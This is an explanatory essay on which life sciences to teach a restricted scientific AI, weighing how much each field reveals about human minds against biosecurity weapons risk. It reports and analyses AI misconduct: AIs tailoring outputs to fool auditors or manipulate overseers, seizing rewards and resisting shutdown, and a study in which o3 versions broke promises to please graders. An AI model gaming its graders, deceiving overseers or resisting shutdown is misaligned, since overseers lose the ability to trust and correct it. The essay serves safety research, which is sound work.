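# Choosing which life sciences to teach a restricted AI: knowledge of human minds versus weapons risk

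## Why an AI might be taught only some of the life sciences

A restricted scientific AI is one that its developers deliberately train on some scientific fields but not others. Most leading AI models learn from internet-scale collections of text that cover nearly every subject. Some AI safety researchers have proposed teaching an AI meant to do science fewer subjects, because an AI that knows little about people should be less able to manipulate them. Biosecurity researchers, who work to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease, have separately proposed keeping certain biological data out of AI training, because a model that learns from it could help someone make a weapon.

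Suppose a designer is building an AI to search for new medicines, and must decide whether to teach it virology and whether to teach it psychiatry. Psychiatry deals almost entirely with what people believe and want, while little of virology does, since it studies how viruses enter cells, copy themselves and spread. A designer who fears that the AI might one day work against its overseers would therefore teach it virology and withhold psychiatry. A designer who fears that somebody might use the AI to start an epidemic would do the opposite, since expert knowledge of viruses, unlike expert knowledge of depression, could help with that. Either choice would also limit the AI's medical uses, because it would be a poor tool for developing vaccines without virology and could do little about mental illness without psychiatry.

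### The two risks and how they attach to a field

Misuse means a person using an AI to do deliberate harm, while misalignment means an AI pursuing ends its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates the two by which party has the bad intent. It gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI's help to attack critical infrastructure, which is misuse, and of an AI that gives its overseers confident answers that survive scrutiny but that it knows are wrong, which is misalignment. The paper uses "knows" loosely, so the definition also covers an AI with a learned, instinctive bias. The categories can overlap, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its parameters.

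The distinction matters to a designer because the remedies differ, and vetting users offers little protection against an AI whose own aims are wrong. Shah and colleagues address misuse mainly by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, through security, monitoring and access restrictions. They address misalignment by training the AI under good oversight and, in case that fails, treating it as an untrusted insider.

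A human model is whatever an AI has learned that lets it predict how people think, judge or behave. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, used the term a little more narrowly, for models that an AI system builds from expressions of human values or in imitation of human thinking. Of their several reasons to be wary of human models, the one they stressed most is that these models make an AI's work harder to check. For example, an AI might design a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers might test it on invented city data and find that the plans look good. If the AI has no human model, this is fair evidence that the plans are good, because the AI had no means of aiming at the engineers' approval. If the AI can predict what engineers approve of, the plans may look good partly for that reason. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests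 instead of the material, so that a better score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook, so a flaw in its design could do more damage. Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard these arguments as decisive, and the arguments rest on reasoning rather than experiment. They also conceded that an AI without a human model is harder to put to use, since human preferences are a main source of information about which results are useful. And they acknowledged that it may be impossible to avoid human models completely, because even an abstract puzzle reveals something about the people who set it.

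If the danger is an AI's models of humans, some fields bring more of it than others. A field's psychological entanglement, or entanglement for short, is how much an AI would learn about human minds by learning that field. Psychiatry has a lot of it and virology has little.

A field's biosecurity hazard, or hazard for short, is the extent to which knowledge of it would help someone deliberately cause biological harm. Hazardous knowledge is usually dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. For example, a virologist's training could in principle be used to make a weapon as well as a treatment, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points out. Most of biology is far less hazardous. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) judge pathogen data by what an AI could learn to do with it, and would leave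 the vast majority of biological data unrestricted.

### Language models and biological AI models

What an AI learns about a field also depends on the form of its training data. A language model learns virology from papers, textbooks and online discussions, mixed with everything else that people write down. This text is enough to produce real expertise. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken, scored in the 95th percentile of experts on a test of virology skills.

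A biological AI model learns from biological data instead. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) defines the class as models "trained on or capable of meaningfully manipulating substantial quantities of biological data". The data may be DNA sequences, protein sequences, protein structures or images, and the output is often biological data too, such as a predicted structure or a new protein design. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a recent example that learned from genomes and can predict what a genetic variation will do.

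The same field can be more or less entangled with knowledge of human minds depending on the format of the training data. DNA contains no sentences, so it is hard to see how a model trained only on DNA could learn much about persuasion or deceit, even if some of the DNA is human. Virology prose carries traces of the virologists who wrote it, which are almost entirely absent from a table of protein sequences. Using the table instead of prose does not reduce the hazard in the same way, because the sequences may be exactly what a model needs to design something dangerous.

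Biological AI models and language models are increasingly used together. Biological models are hard to use because the operator has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, often write custom code and interpret technical outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, warns that AI agents (language models equipped to plan and use other software) can take over much of that work. Pannu and colleagues also describe advances in the two kinds of model as complementary. This complicates the design of a restricted AI, because a biological model that has no model of human minds may end up controlled by a language model that has a very good one.

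### Hubinger's STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gave a fairly precise early description of an AI trained on science and little else. It compared eleven ways of building a powerful AI that would not turn against people. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In one of the proposals, "STEM AI" (short for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that it was not processing anything else. The purpose was to get a powerful problem-solver with no model of humans, which would therefore be much less able to trick the people in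 charge of it. Hubinger cited Kumar and Garrabrant for the underlying argument.

Hubinger put every proposal through the same four tests. Two concern alignment. "Outer alignment" is whether anyone would want an AI that perfectly pursued its training objective. "Inner alignment" is whether the training would produce an AI that pursues that objective rather than another one it picked up along the way. The other two tests concern competitiveness. One is whether a leading team could train an AI this way without losing its lead, and the other is whether the finished AI would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

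STEM AI probably fails the test of outer alignment. Hubinger thought that, in the limit, the AI best at solving scientific problems would have "convergent instrumental goals", aims such as gathering resources that help with almost any task, and that these would set it at odds with humans. Ignorance of psychology makes such goals harder to act on but does not remove the incentive to pursue them. The hope was to achieve inner alignment, training a model that never came near this limit because it never considered anything beyond its scientific sandbox.

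Hubinger also objected that a model that thinks only about science might still create other models, which might think about the outside world. He suggested that developers could either try to prevent the model from developing any internal search for ways to reach goals, or make sure that any such search was "myopic", meaning that it judged each output against a fixed standard and ignored later consequences. He suspected that either would be easier in an AI that did not model humans, because modelling an agent such as a person makes an AI more likely to become agent-like itself. But he called the right approach "somewhat unclear", and concluded that STEM AI might be aligned if techniques that did not yet exist turned out to work.

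Hubinger had mixed views on how useful STEM AI would be. Whether developers could afford to train it would depend on how hard scientific problems proved for machine learning compared with language or robotics, and in 2020 he could cite only early successes in theorem proving and protein folding. The genome model that the Frontier Model Forum describes suggests that training on biological data alone can produce a capable model, though such a model is far from the general scientific reasoner Hubinger had in mind. He considered the finished system's narrowness one of the proposal's biggest problems. But he noted that solving purely scientific problems could bring enormous economic gains and cures for major illnesses, so somebody who wants advanced AI mainly for those benefits might find STEM AI a perfectly acceptable substitute. Unlike every other proposal on the list, it could not help with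 research on aligning later AIs, and he warned that its discoveries might make the world more dangerous in the meantime.

### MIRI's two-step medical AI

Hubinger's STEM AI works on abstract problems, but medical knowledge mostly comes in papers, which people write for other people. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025) addresses this difficulty. It considers a hypothetical in which a single international project develops advanced AI, all other development is banned, and the project has orders to stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI asks how such a project might get the most medical benefit at the least risk.

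The suggestion is to have a weak AI, too limited to be dangerous, read the medical literature and translate the bare medical facts into a special-purpose language. The developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone. The new AI would learn medicine without learning about human psychology, about reprogramming itself, or even that a larger world exists.

The translation is necessary because scientific papers also mention the outside world. MIRI argues that they are detailed enough to reveal many facts about their authors, and so about how humans think. It would therefore not train even a biology-only or physics-only AI directly on current papers. It thinks some subjects, including human psychology and computer programming, would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would, and the translation is meant to keep those subjects out.

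MIRI does not claim that this restriction makes the AI safe. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," MIRI argues, and an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually start to reason about that world. Some medical problems also reward general intelligence, so training an AI to be good at medicine trains its general intelligence too. The restriction might still let the project push a narrow AI far enough to find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning sign appeared. MIRI would count as a warning sign even the sort of behaviour that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, routinely showed. At the first such sign, the project would have to shut down rather than try one patch after another until the sign went away.

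MIRI does not recommend this project. It calls it "extremely dangerous" even with unlimited time and a free hand, and thinks that if the project did produce powerful biomedical AI, most ways of running it would kill everyone on Earth. It does not expect the idea to work in practice. It would trust at most about ten people to run such a project, and says governments should not take its word even for those. It advises stopping the development of advanced AI, and raises the medical case mainly because it could not honestly call the idea impossible.

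The preference for a halt has since become a draft treaty, initially between the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic that training requires. The summary estimates that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. The treaty's technical body could still authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes, and the limits on research would not apply to medical diagnosis or scientific discovery. A restricted medical AI is therefore one of the few ambitious uses of AI that MIRI's policy might permit.

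### Two bodies of research

Hubinger and MIRI both sort knowledge by how likely it is to make a misaligned AI dangerous, not by how much it would help a person make a weapon. Hubinger's STEM category includes virology along with geology and algebra, and his leading example of a beneficial problem is protein folding. Protein design is a closely related field, and Pannu and colleagues quote a warning from the scientists Baker and Church that AI models for designing proteins could be misused. MIRI's translation step doesn't screen for weapons risk either. Given a paper on a dangerous virus, it would remove traces of the virologists but keep the facts about the virus, which are what worry biosecurity researchers.

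The omission is understandable, since the paper addressed a different question. Biosecurity research has a matching gap. Bloomfield and colleagues cite work on genomics, data security and the regulation of research, but almost nothing on misalignment.

A few publications consider both misalignment and misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that the two risks trade off against each other in a future AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned AI of this kind may seize power for itself, while an aligned one will serve whoever controls it, including a would-be dictator. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. However, this trade-off concerns techniques for shaping an AI's goals and does not help a designer choose between teaching virology and psychiatry.

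Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They suggested that the same method might reduce misalignment. For that purpose, they proposed removing AI research that describes how a model could deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour, but they did not propose removing psychology.

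Comparing the life sciences on both entanglement and hazard therefore requires combining two literatures that seldom cite each other, and neither has tested the resulting inference. The two also differ in their level of detail. MIRI writes about whole subjects, such as medicine or human psychology, while Bloomfield and colleagues classify particular kinds of data about particular families of viruses.

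## Ranking fields by how much they reveal about human minds

Ranking the life sciences by how much they reveal about human minds makes sense only if knowledge of people makes an AI more dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant gave several separate reasons to think so in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Some apply to any AI that has a model of humans, even one it learned by accident from the medical literature, while others apply mainly to an AI built to serve human values.

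### Why a human model might make an AI more dangerous

The earlier transit system example illustrated the argument about audits, or independent checks on an AI's work. The engineers cannot directly observe whether a design is good, only whether it looks good to them, so a lot depends on how often bad designs look good.

Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good and that the engineers approve 90% of good designs. If the AI understands transport but not engineers, the engineers might approve only 5% of bad designs, so an approved design has a two-in-three chance of being good. If the AI has learned what engineers like, they might approve 60% of bad designs, and the chance falls to one in seven, though the engineers would see no difference between the two cases.

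An AI without a human model still has this problem to some degree. When engineers reject a flawed design and debug the AI that produced it, they keep making changes until they can no longer see anything wrong, which also favours designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only between one version of the AI and the next, while an AI with a human model can tailor each output to its audience.

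A human model would also help an AI do other things its overseers would object to, such as breaking into secure systems or hiding its activity. Kumar and Garrabrant worry partly that an ordinary bug could cause manipulation, because they think an AI that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them.

A bug could also cause an AI built for one limited task to pursue some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be abstract, like solving puzzles, rather than closely connected to human preferences. In their toy example, a bug reverses the sign of the AI's objective. An AI built to maximise human wellbeing would then try to make people as miserable as possible, whereas a puzzle-solver would merely avoid solving puzzles.

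If an AI cared about people, somebody could try to control it by threatening to hurt them, even if its values were exactly right. Such threats might be more effective if the developers had encoded human values better.

Predicting people might also create unexpected agents with their own goals inside the AI. People pursue goals, and one way to predict a goal-directed reasoner is to search through possible reasoners for one that behaves the same way. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human models increase this risk only slightly. Such models also raise a moral concern, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

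The arguments about audits and manipulation matter most when choosing which fields to teach, because they apply whatever the AI is for. The arguments about corrupted values and threats concern an AI whose objective refers to what people want, and an AI that designs enzymes may not need such an objective.

### Mutual information

Kumar and Garrabrant state some of these arguments in terms of mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much one thing reveals about another. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the formula is:

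I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value separately, and the sum covers every pair of values. The result is in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information.

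In the audit argument, X is the AI's output and Y is the human judgement that checks it. Suppose engineers approve half of all designs, and half of all designs include a large central station. If the station has nothing to do with approval, knowing whether a design includes one reveals zero bits about the engineers' verdict. If they approve exactly the designs that include one, it reveals one bit. If the station and the verdict match 90% of the time, it reveals about 0.53 bits. Some mutual information is harmless, since competent engineers tend to approve good designs. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned about the extra mutual information that comes from the AI modelling the engineers. In their argument about bugs, X is everything the AI knows and Y is what people prefer, and they want the mutual information to be low in case something goes wrong.

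The same formula defines entanglement more precisely. If X is a field's training data and Y is the set of facts about how people think, the field's entanglement is roughly I(X;Y). This is an approximation because two bodies of knowledge can share information for uninteresting reasons. For example, enzymes and brains both obey the laws of chemistry, so a chemistry dataset has some mutual information with psychology but would be of little use to a manipulator.

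One correction is to count only what a field reveals about minds to someone who already knows physics and other background facts. Information theorists call this conditional mutual information and write it I(X;Y|Z), where Z is the background knowledge. An audience member suggested something similar at Garrabrant's 2021 public debate on human models. Garrabrant replied that he had never intended plain mutual information as the test of whether an AI models people, and that the right concept might not exist yet. Nobody could calculate either quantity for a whole science, because that would require probabilities for every possible combination of scientific literature and human psychology. The ranking therefore has to rely on judgement, though the formula clarifies what it should track.

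### What a field studies and who wrote it down

A field can reveal human minds through its subject or through its authors. Psychiatry does so through its subject. Enzyme chemistry, which studies how proteins speed up reactions, does not, but its authors still anticipate reviewers' objections, hedge their claims and explain why their work deserves attention. A model will predict the text of their papers better if it learns these habits.

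MIRI's proposal to have a weak AI translate papers into bare facts would remove only what the papers reveal about their authors. A translated enzyme paper would contain little about people, but a translated psychiatry paper would still contain findings about minds, such as "people with depression tend to expect bad outcomes." MIRI also wants the translated material to exclude human psychology, so the developers would still have to choose suitable subjects. Even then, the selection of facts would reveal something about the people who collected them. For instance, the medical literature contains far more about human diseases than about beetle diseases.

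Papers in every field have human authors, so if a designer trains an AI on ordinary papers, the traces people leave in their writing may matter more than any difference in subject between, say, virology and immunology. A ranking of fields is more useful once the designer has translated the papers or replaced them with measurements.

MIRI gives its own list of subjects that it guesses would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

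- computer programming
- computer science
- AI research
- human psychology
- predicting individual people
- game theory, for reasoning about conflicts
- decision theory, for reasoning about the AI's own goals and their long-term implications

MIRI notes that all large language models already practise predicting individuals, since they learn by predicting what a writer will put next. But only two of the seven subjects on MIRI's list are about human minds. The other five concern computers, or goals and conflict in general, which entanglement does not measure. A life science can therefore have low entanglement and still teach something on the list. For example, genomics depends heavily on programming, and evolutionary biologists use game theory to explain contests between animals.

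### Seven life sciences in order

MIRI does not rank fields within the life sciences. The table below orders them from least to most entangled. The order is a judgement, not a measurement, and it considers each field's subject but not its authors.

| Field | What it mainly studies | Where human minds come in |
|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | How a protein's sequence determines its shape and function | Almost nowhere |
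| Bacteriology | Bacteria, many of which never infect people | Hygiene and the use of antibiotics |
| Virology | How viruses enter cells, copy themselves and spread | Social contact and willingness to be vaccinated |
| Immunology | How the body recognises and fights disease | Patients' accounts of symptoms, and the effects of stress |
| Cancer biology | Why cells grow out of control | Smoking and other habits, pain, and choices about treatment |
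| Neuropharmacology | How drugs act on the nervous system | Changes in mood, craving, perception and behaviour |
| Psychiatry | Disorders of mood, thought and behaviour | Throughout |

Protein engineering comes first, as the field that reveals least about human minds, because a project can be completed without any facts about people. The designer wants a protein that binds a certain molecule or survives a certain temperature, and an instrument can measure whether it does. Bacteriology and virology are nearly tied, but bacteriology reveals slightly less because so much of it concerns soil, oceans and industry. Many of the best-studied viruses spread from person to person, and predicting their spread requires knowing something about how people behave.

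Immunology and cancer biology also rank close together. Both are mostly about cells and draw on human patients, but cancer research deals more with how patients behave. Doctors ask what a patient smoked, how much pain a treatment causes and whether a few more months of life are worth it. An AI that read the answers would learn something about fear and how people weigh the future.

The gap between cancer biology and neuropharmacology is much wider than any gap among the first five fields. Those five deal with minds mainly through clinical trials and public health, and a designer could drop that material and keep most of the science. In neuropharmacology, researchers are often looking for an effect on the mind. Antidepressant trials, for example, measure mood, usually by asking people how they feel. Neuropharmacology still ranks below psychiatry because much of it concerns receptors and chemistry,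 which researchers can study in cells and animals. Psychiatry includes interviews, case histories and talking therapies, which are methods for changing what people believe and do through conversation, and little else in the life sciences would be so directly useful to a manipulator.

These positions describe typical work in each field, and there are exceptions. A table of gene variants associated with schizophrenia belongs to psychiatry, but it reveals less about minds than interviews with people who refused a vaccine against a virus.

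### The Garrabrant–Shah debate

The ranking assumes that an AI's knowledge of people depends mostly on what it studies. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, supported this assumption when he discussed it with Garrabrant in February 2021. He imagined a scale from 0 to 10 for how much an AI models humans, and argued that an AI's place on the scale depends mainly on the task its developers set, rather than on whether humans supply the feedback that trains it. Human experts could train an AI to do excellent physics without teaching it very much about people.

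Garrabrant replied that human overseers often judge how an AI reached an answer as well as whether the answer is right. A physics result can be fairly independent of the person who checks it, but a judgement about good reasoning reveals a lot about the judge. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He guessed, using a number he said he had made up, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics AI by ten. In an AI for sales or marketing, it might add 1%.

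If Shah's guess is roughly right, the way developers supervise an AI matters most for the fields with the least entanglement. A designer might choose protein engineering because it reveals little about people, but then teach the AI much of that knowledge anyway by having protein engineers grade its reasoning. Supervision matters less in psychiatry because the AI would learn about people from the subject itself.

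Shah nevertheless thought human oversight was worthwhile. The AI would learn something about its overseers, but he expected them to supervise it well enough to prevent manipulation. Garrabrant agreed that withholding such feedback is also dangerous, because an AI that had to use something like evolution to discover how to reason might think in ways that nobody understands. He thought the two risks were different in kind and was unsure which was greater, and he saw this as a reason to investigate both approaches.

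His main reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019. He thought that developers who inspected an AI's internal workings might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He had almost no hope that they could distinguish modelling people for a legitimate purpose from modelling them to manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. If this is right, it matters a great deal whether a field needs any human modelling. Any sign that the AI was thinking about people would be suspicious in protein engineering but normal in psychiatry, where the check would therefore be useless.

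Shah thought an AI could almost certainly do superhuman science in some cases without learning from humans, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold fits protein engineering's place at the bottom of the ranking, but it does not show that the rest of biology would work the same way. Shah would have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without human examples, because learning from people is so much easier. He and Garrabrant both thought a scientific AI with no human model was unlikely to work out. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore it anyway, because he was pessimistic about the alternatives. Shah thought an approach based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

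### What an AI could work out for itself

A more capable AI would need less direct teaching about people. Shah thought a scientific AI would be safer at somewhat above human ability, because it would have to understand its overseers to fool them until it was strong enough to defy them. He thought the opposite of vastly more capable AIs. If such an AI had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it might then learn about humans very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this kind of AI forever.

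MIRI makes a similar point about training data in the passage quoted earlier, which compares medical facts to shadows. Suppose a dataset of clinical trials records only doses and outcomes. An AI might still notice that researchers give some patients a pill containing no drug, and that many of these patients report feeling better. It could then infer that patients have expectations, that these expectations affect what they report, and that the researchers know this.

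MIRI also thinks that a powerful enough AI could deduce computer programming and invent machine learning, as humanity did. The developers of its medical AI would therefore have to stop before the AI began to think about outside agents who might shut it off. MIRI regards every new skill as a "safety burden", though some are heavier than others. Ranking fields by entanglement compares them on part of that burden. The ranking cannot show how capable an AI may become before it starts to fill in what its developers left out, and neither MIRI nor Shah offers an estimate.

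### Where misaligned drives come from

Low entanglement might also make an AI less likely to be misaligned in the first place, if AIs acquire dangerous goals by imitating people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can happen. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and people have goals. A prompt leads the model to write as a certain kind of person would, and some kinds of people, put in the AI's position, would try to preserve themselves or deceive the user. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) claims more cautiously that training on human writing "plausibly leads to imitating human drives". Further training that rewards answers for pleasing human evaluators makes the problem worse. An AI that never saw human writing would avoid this source of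 misalignment.

In the 2026 paper, however, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping human writing and labelling it, rather than withholding subjects. A sentence would enter the training data as a record that a certain author made a certain claim on a certain date, so that the AI would treat a goal expressed in the text as evidence about its author instead of adopting it. They would also avoid rewarding the AI for the consequences of its answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but they specify only what the labelling system must do and have not supplied a finished algorithm. The resulting AI could model human minds very well without having goals of its own. If the method failed, developers would have the sort of AI that Kumar and Garrabrant warn about.

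Imitation is also only one of two sources of misalignment that Bengio and colleagues identified in 2025. The other is reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI by rewarding it for good results. Bengio and colleagues compare such an AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown, it can take the fish. An AI that took control of its own rewards would also have to stop people from switching it off, but it could realise this without a deep understanding of the human mind. Working out how to tamper with the rewards would take a good understanding of computing and machine learning. Withholding computer science might therefore help more against this danger than withholding psychiatry.

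Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to serve whatever scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that made it choose between keeping a promise and finishing the task.

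| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's honesty seems to have depended largely on whether it predicted that honesty would score well. In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers.

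The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

Both studies tested language models, which know a great deal about people, so neither directly tested a restricted scientific AI. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about the grader or the oversight process, and an AI that had never learned about graders might have no such beliefs. But a grader can be a computer program, and an AI could learn what it rewards without learning anything about people. For example, if a program scores protein designs by their predicted stability, an AI could learn to exploit errors in the prediction.

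An AI can also learn the wrong goal without knowing that it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. They also mention a pneumonia-detection system that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Neither mistake required understanding people. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that reinforcement learning agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training conditions.

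Imitation and reward may also work together. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of an AI model called Beam describe how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning, using an idea from population genetics:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Their product, Δθ, is how much the training strengthens the behaviour in each batch. The Beam developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, when it has learned mainly by imitating examples, helps predict its later behaviour. But how often a behaviour occurs can change greatly once the rewards begin.

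Low entanglement might help if a model first picks up the habit of deceiving people from human writing. Removing that writing would lower π in the formula, and a behaviour that never occurs cannot spread. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait spread when it tended to accompany high-scoring actions, even though the reward took no account of it, but it could not spread when none of the available actions showed it.

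Making a behaviour rare does not remove it, though. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking starts out very unlikely but still dominates by the end of training if the training tasks are varied enough. The model also suggests that training a restricted scientific AI on only a few kinds of scientific problem should make reward-seeking less likely to take over.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The team has checked it on several models and training methods. Applying it to two otherwise similar scientific AIs, one trained on ordinary papers and the other on translated facts, could help show how much of a misaligned drive comes from human writing and how much from the rewards.

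## Ranking fields by how much they could help make a weapon

A ranking by hazard can draw on more earlier work than a ranking by entanglement, because biosecurity specialists have spent more than two decades deciding which biological knowledge to restrict. But they seldom rank whole fields. They first listed dangerous organisms, then dangerous experiments, and now also try to predict what an AI could do after learning from particular data.

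### Lists of organisms and experiments

The oldest method is to list the viruses, bacteria and toxins that could serve as weapons. The US government uses its list of "select agents" to control which laboratories may hold them, and the Australia Group, an association of exporting countries, uses similar lists to coordinate trade controls. Such lists are easy to follow because an agent is either listed or not.

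In 2004 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed looking at experiments as well. Their report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* named seven kinds of experiment that experts should review in advance, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread more easily. A 2012 US policy combined the two methods. It covered an experiment only if the researchers used one of 15 listed agents and seemed likely to produce one of seven listed effects, so it did not cover work that produced the same effect in an unlisted virus. The government later tried to close this gap with a 2024 policy, which Pannu and colleagues describe. It gave top priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen the researchers started with.

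The government has since replaced all of these rules. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, applies whether or not an agent is on a list. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, undermining vaccines or drugs, and recreating an agent that has died out. Research that might have such a result, but probably would not, can still get funding if an independent panel approves.

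The new policy therefore drops the list of agents but keeps a list of effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that the executive order behind the policy, signed in May 2025, covered activities similar to those in the earlier dual-use rules. The policy is not yet fully in operation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and until they do so and set up the reviews, an existing suspension continues for federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research.

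The policy calls for monitoring AI in biology but does not ban its use in hazardous projects, as Nextgov/FCW's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Researchers may develop biological models and design new agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when somebody proposes to create the agent. A designer choosing training data can therefore learn from the policy which outcomes the government fears, but it has no rule about which data to leave out.

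### What an AI could do with the knowledge

Pannu and colleagues also emphasise effects when they consider AI. They recommend testing biological AI models for "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen, rather than organising the tests around named pathogens. Biotechnologists can move parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous trait may not stay with the listed organism, and an AI might help design something that no list includes. A list can also make people feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

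They would first test for capabilities that could help cause a pandemic among people, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants. A toxin can injure many people, but those people do not pass it on. Ordinary laboratory safety gives more attention to common, smaller accidents, and Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their priorities differ. A simple formula shows why the size of the harm matters so much:

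expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Suppose a toxin attack has a one-in-ten chance of success and would injure 100 people if it succeeded, while an attempt to start a pandemic has a one-in-10,000 chance and would injure 10 million. The expected number of injuries is then 10 for each toxin attack and 1,000 for each attempted pandemic. A field that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic could therefore be more hazardous than one that makes toxin attacks much easier.

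Under this formula, a model's knowledge counts only if it changes one of these quantities. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A model might add much more by saving someone months of trial and error in the laboratory than by reciting a virology textbook.

Most of these capabilities were still prospects when Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025. Scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, which concerned viruses that escape immunity. The rest are hard to measure because finding out whether a biological design works means making and testing it, which could cause an accident. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a model performs a harmless task that requires a similar ability.

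### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Developers test a model's capabilities after training it, but a designer deciding what to teach an AI needs to judge the data beforehand. For this purpose, Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Tier | What an AI could learn from the data |
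|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything that the other four tiers do not cover |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, severity and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people |
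| BDL-4 | What makes a variant spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms, in virus families that could cause human pandemics |

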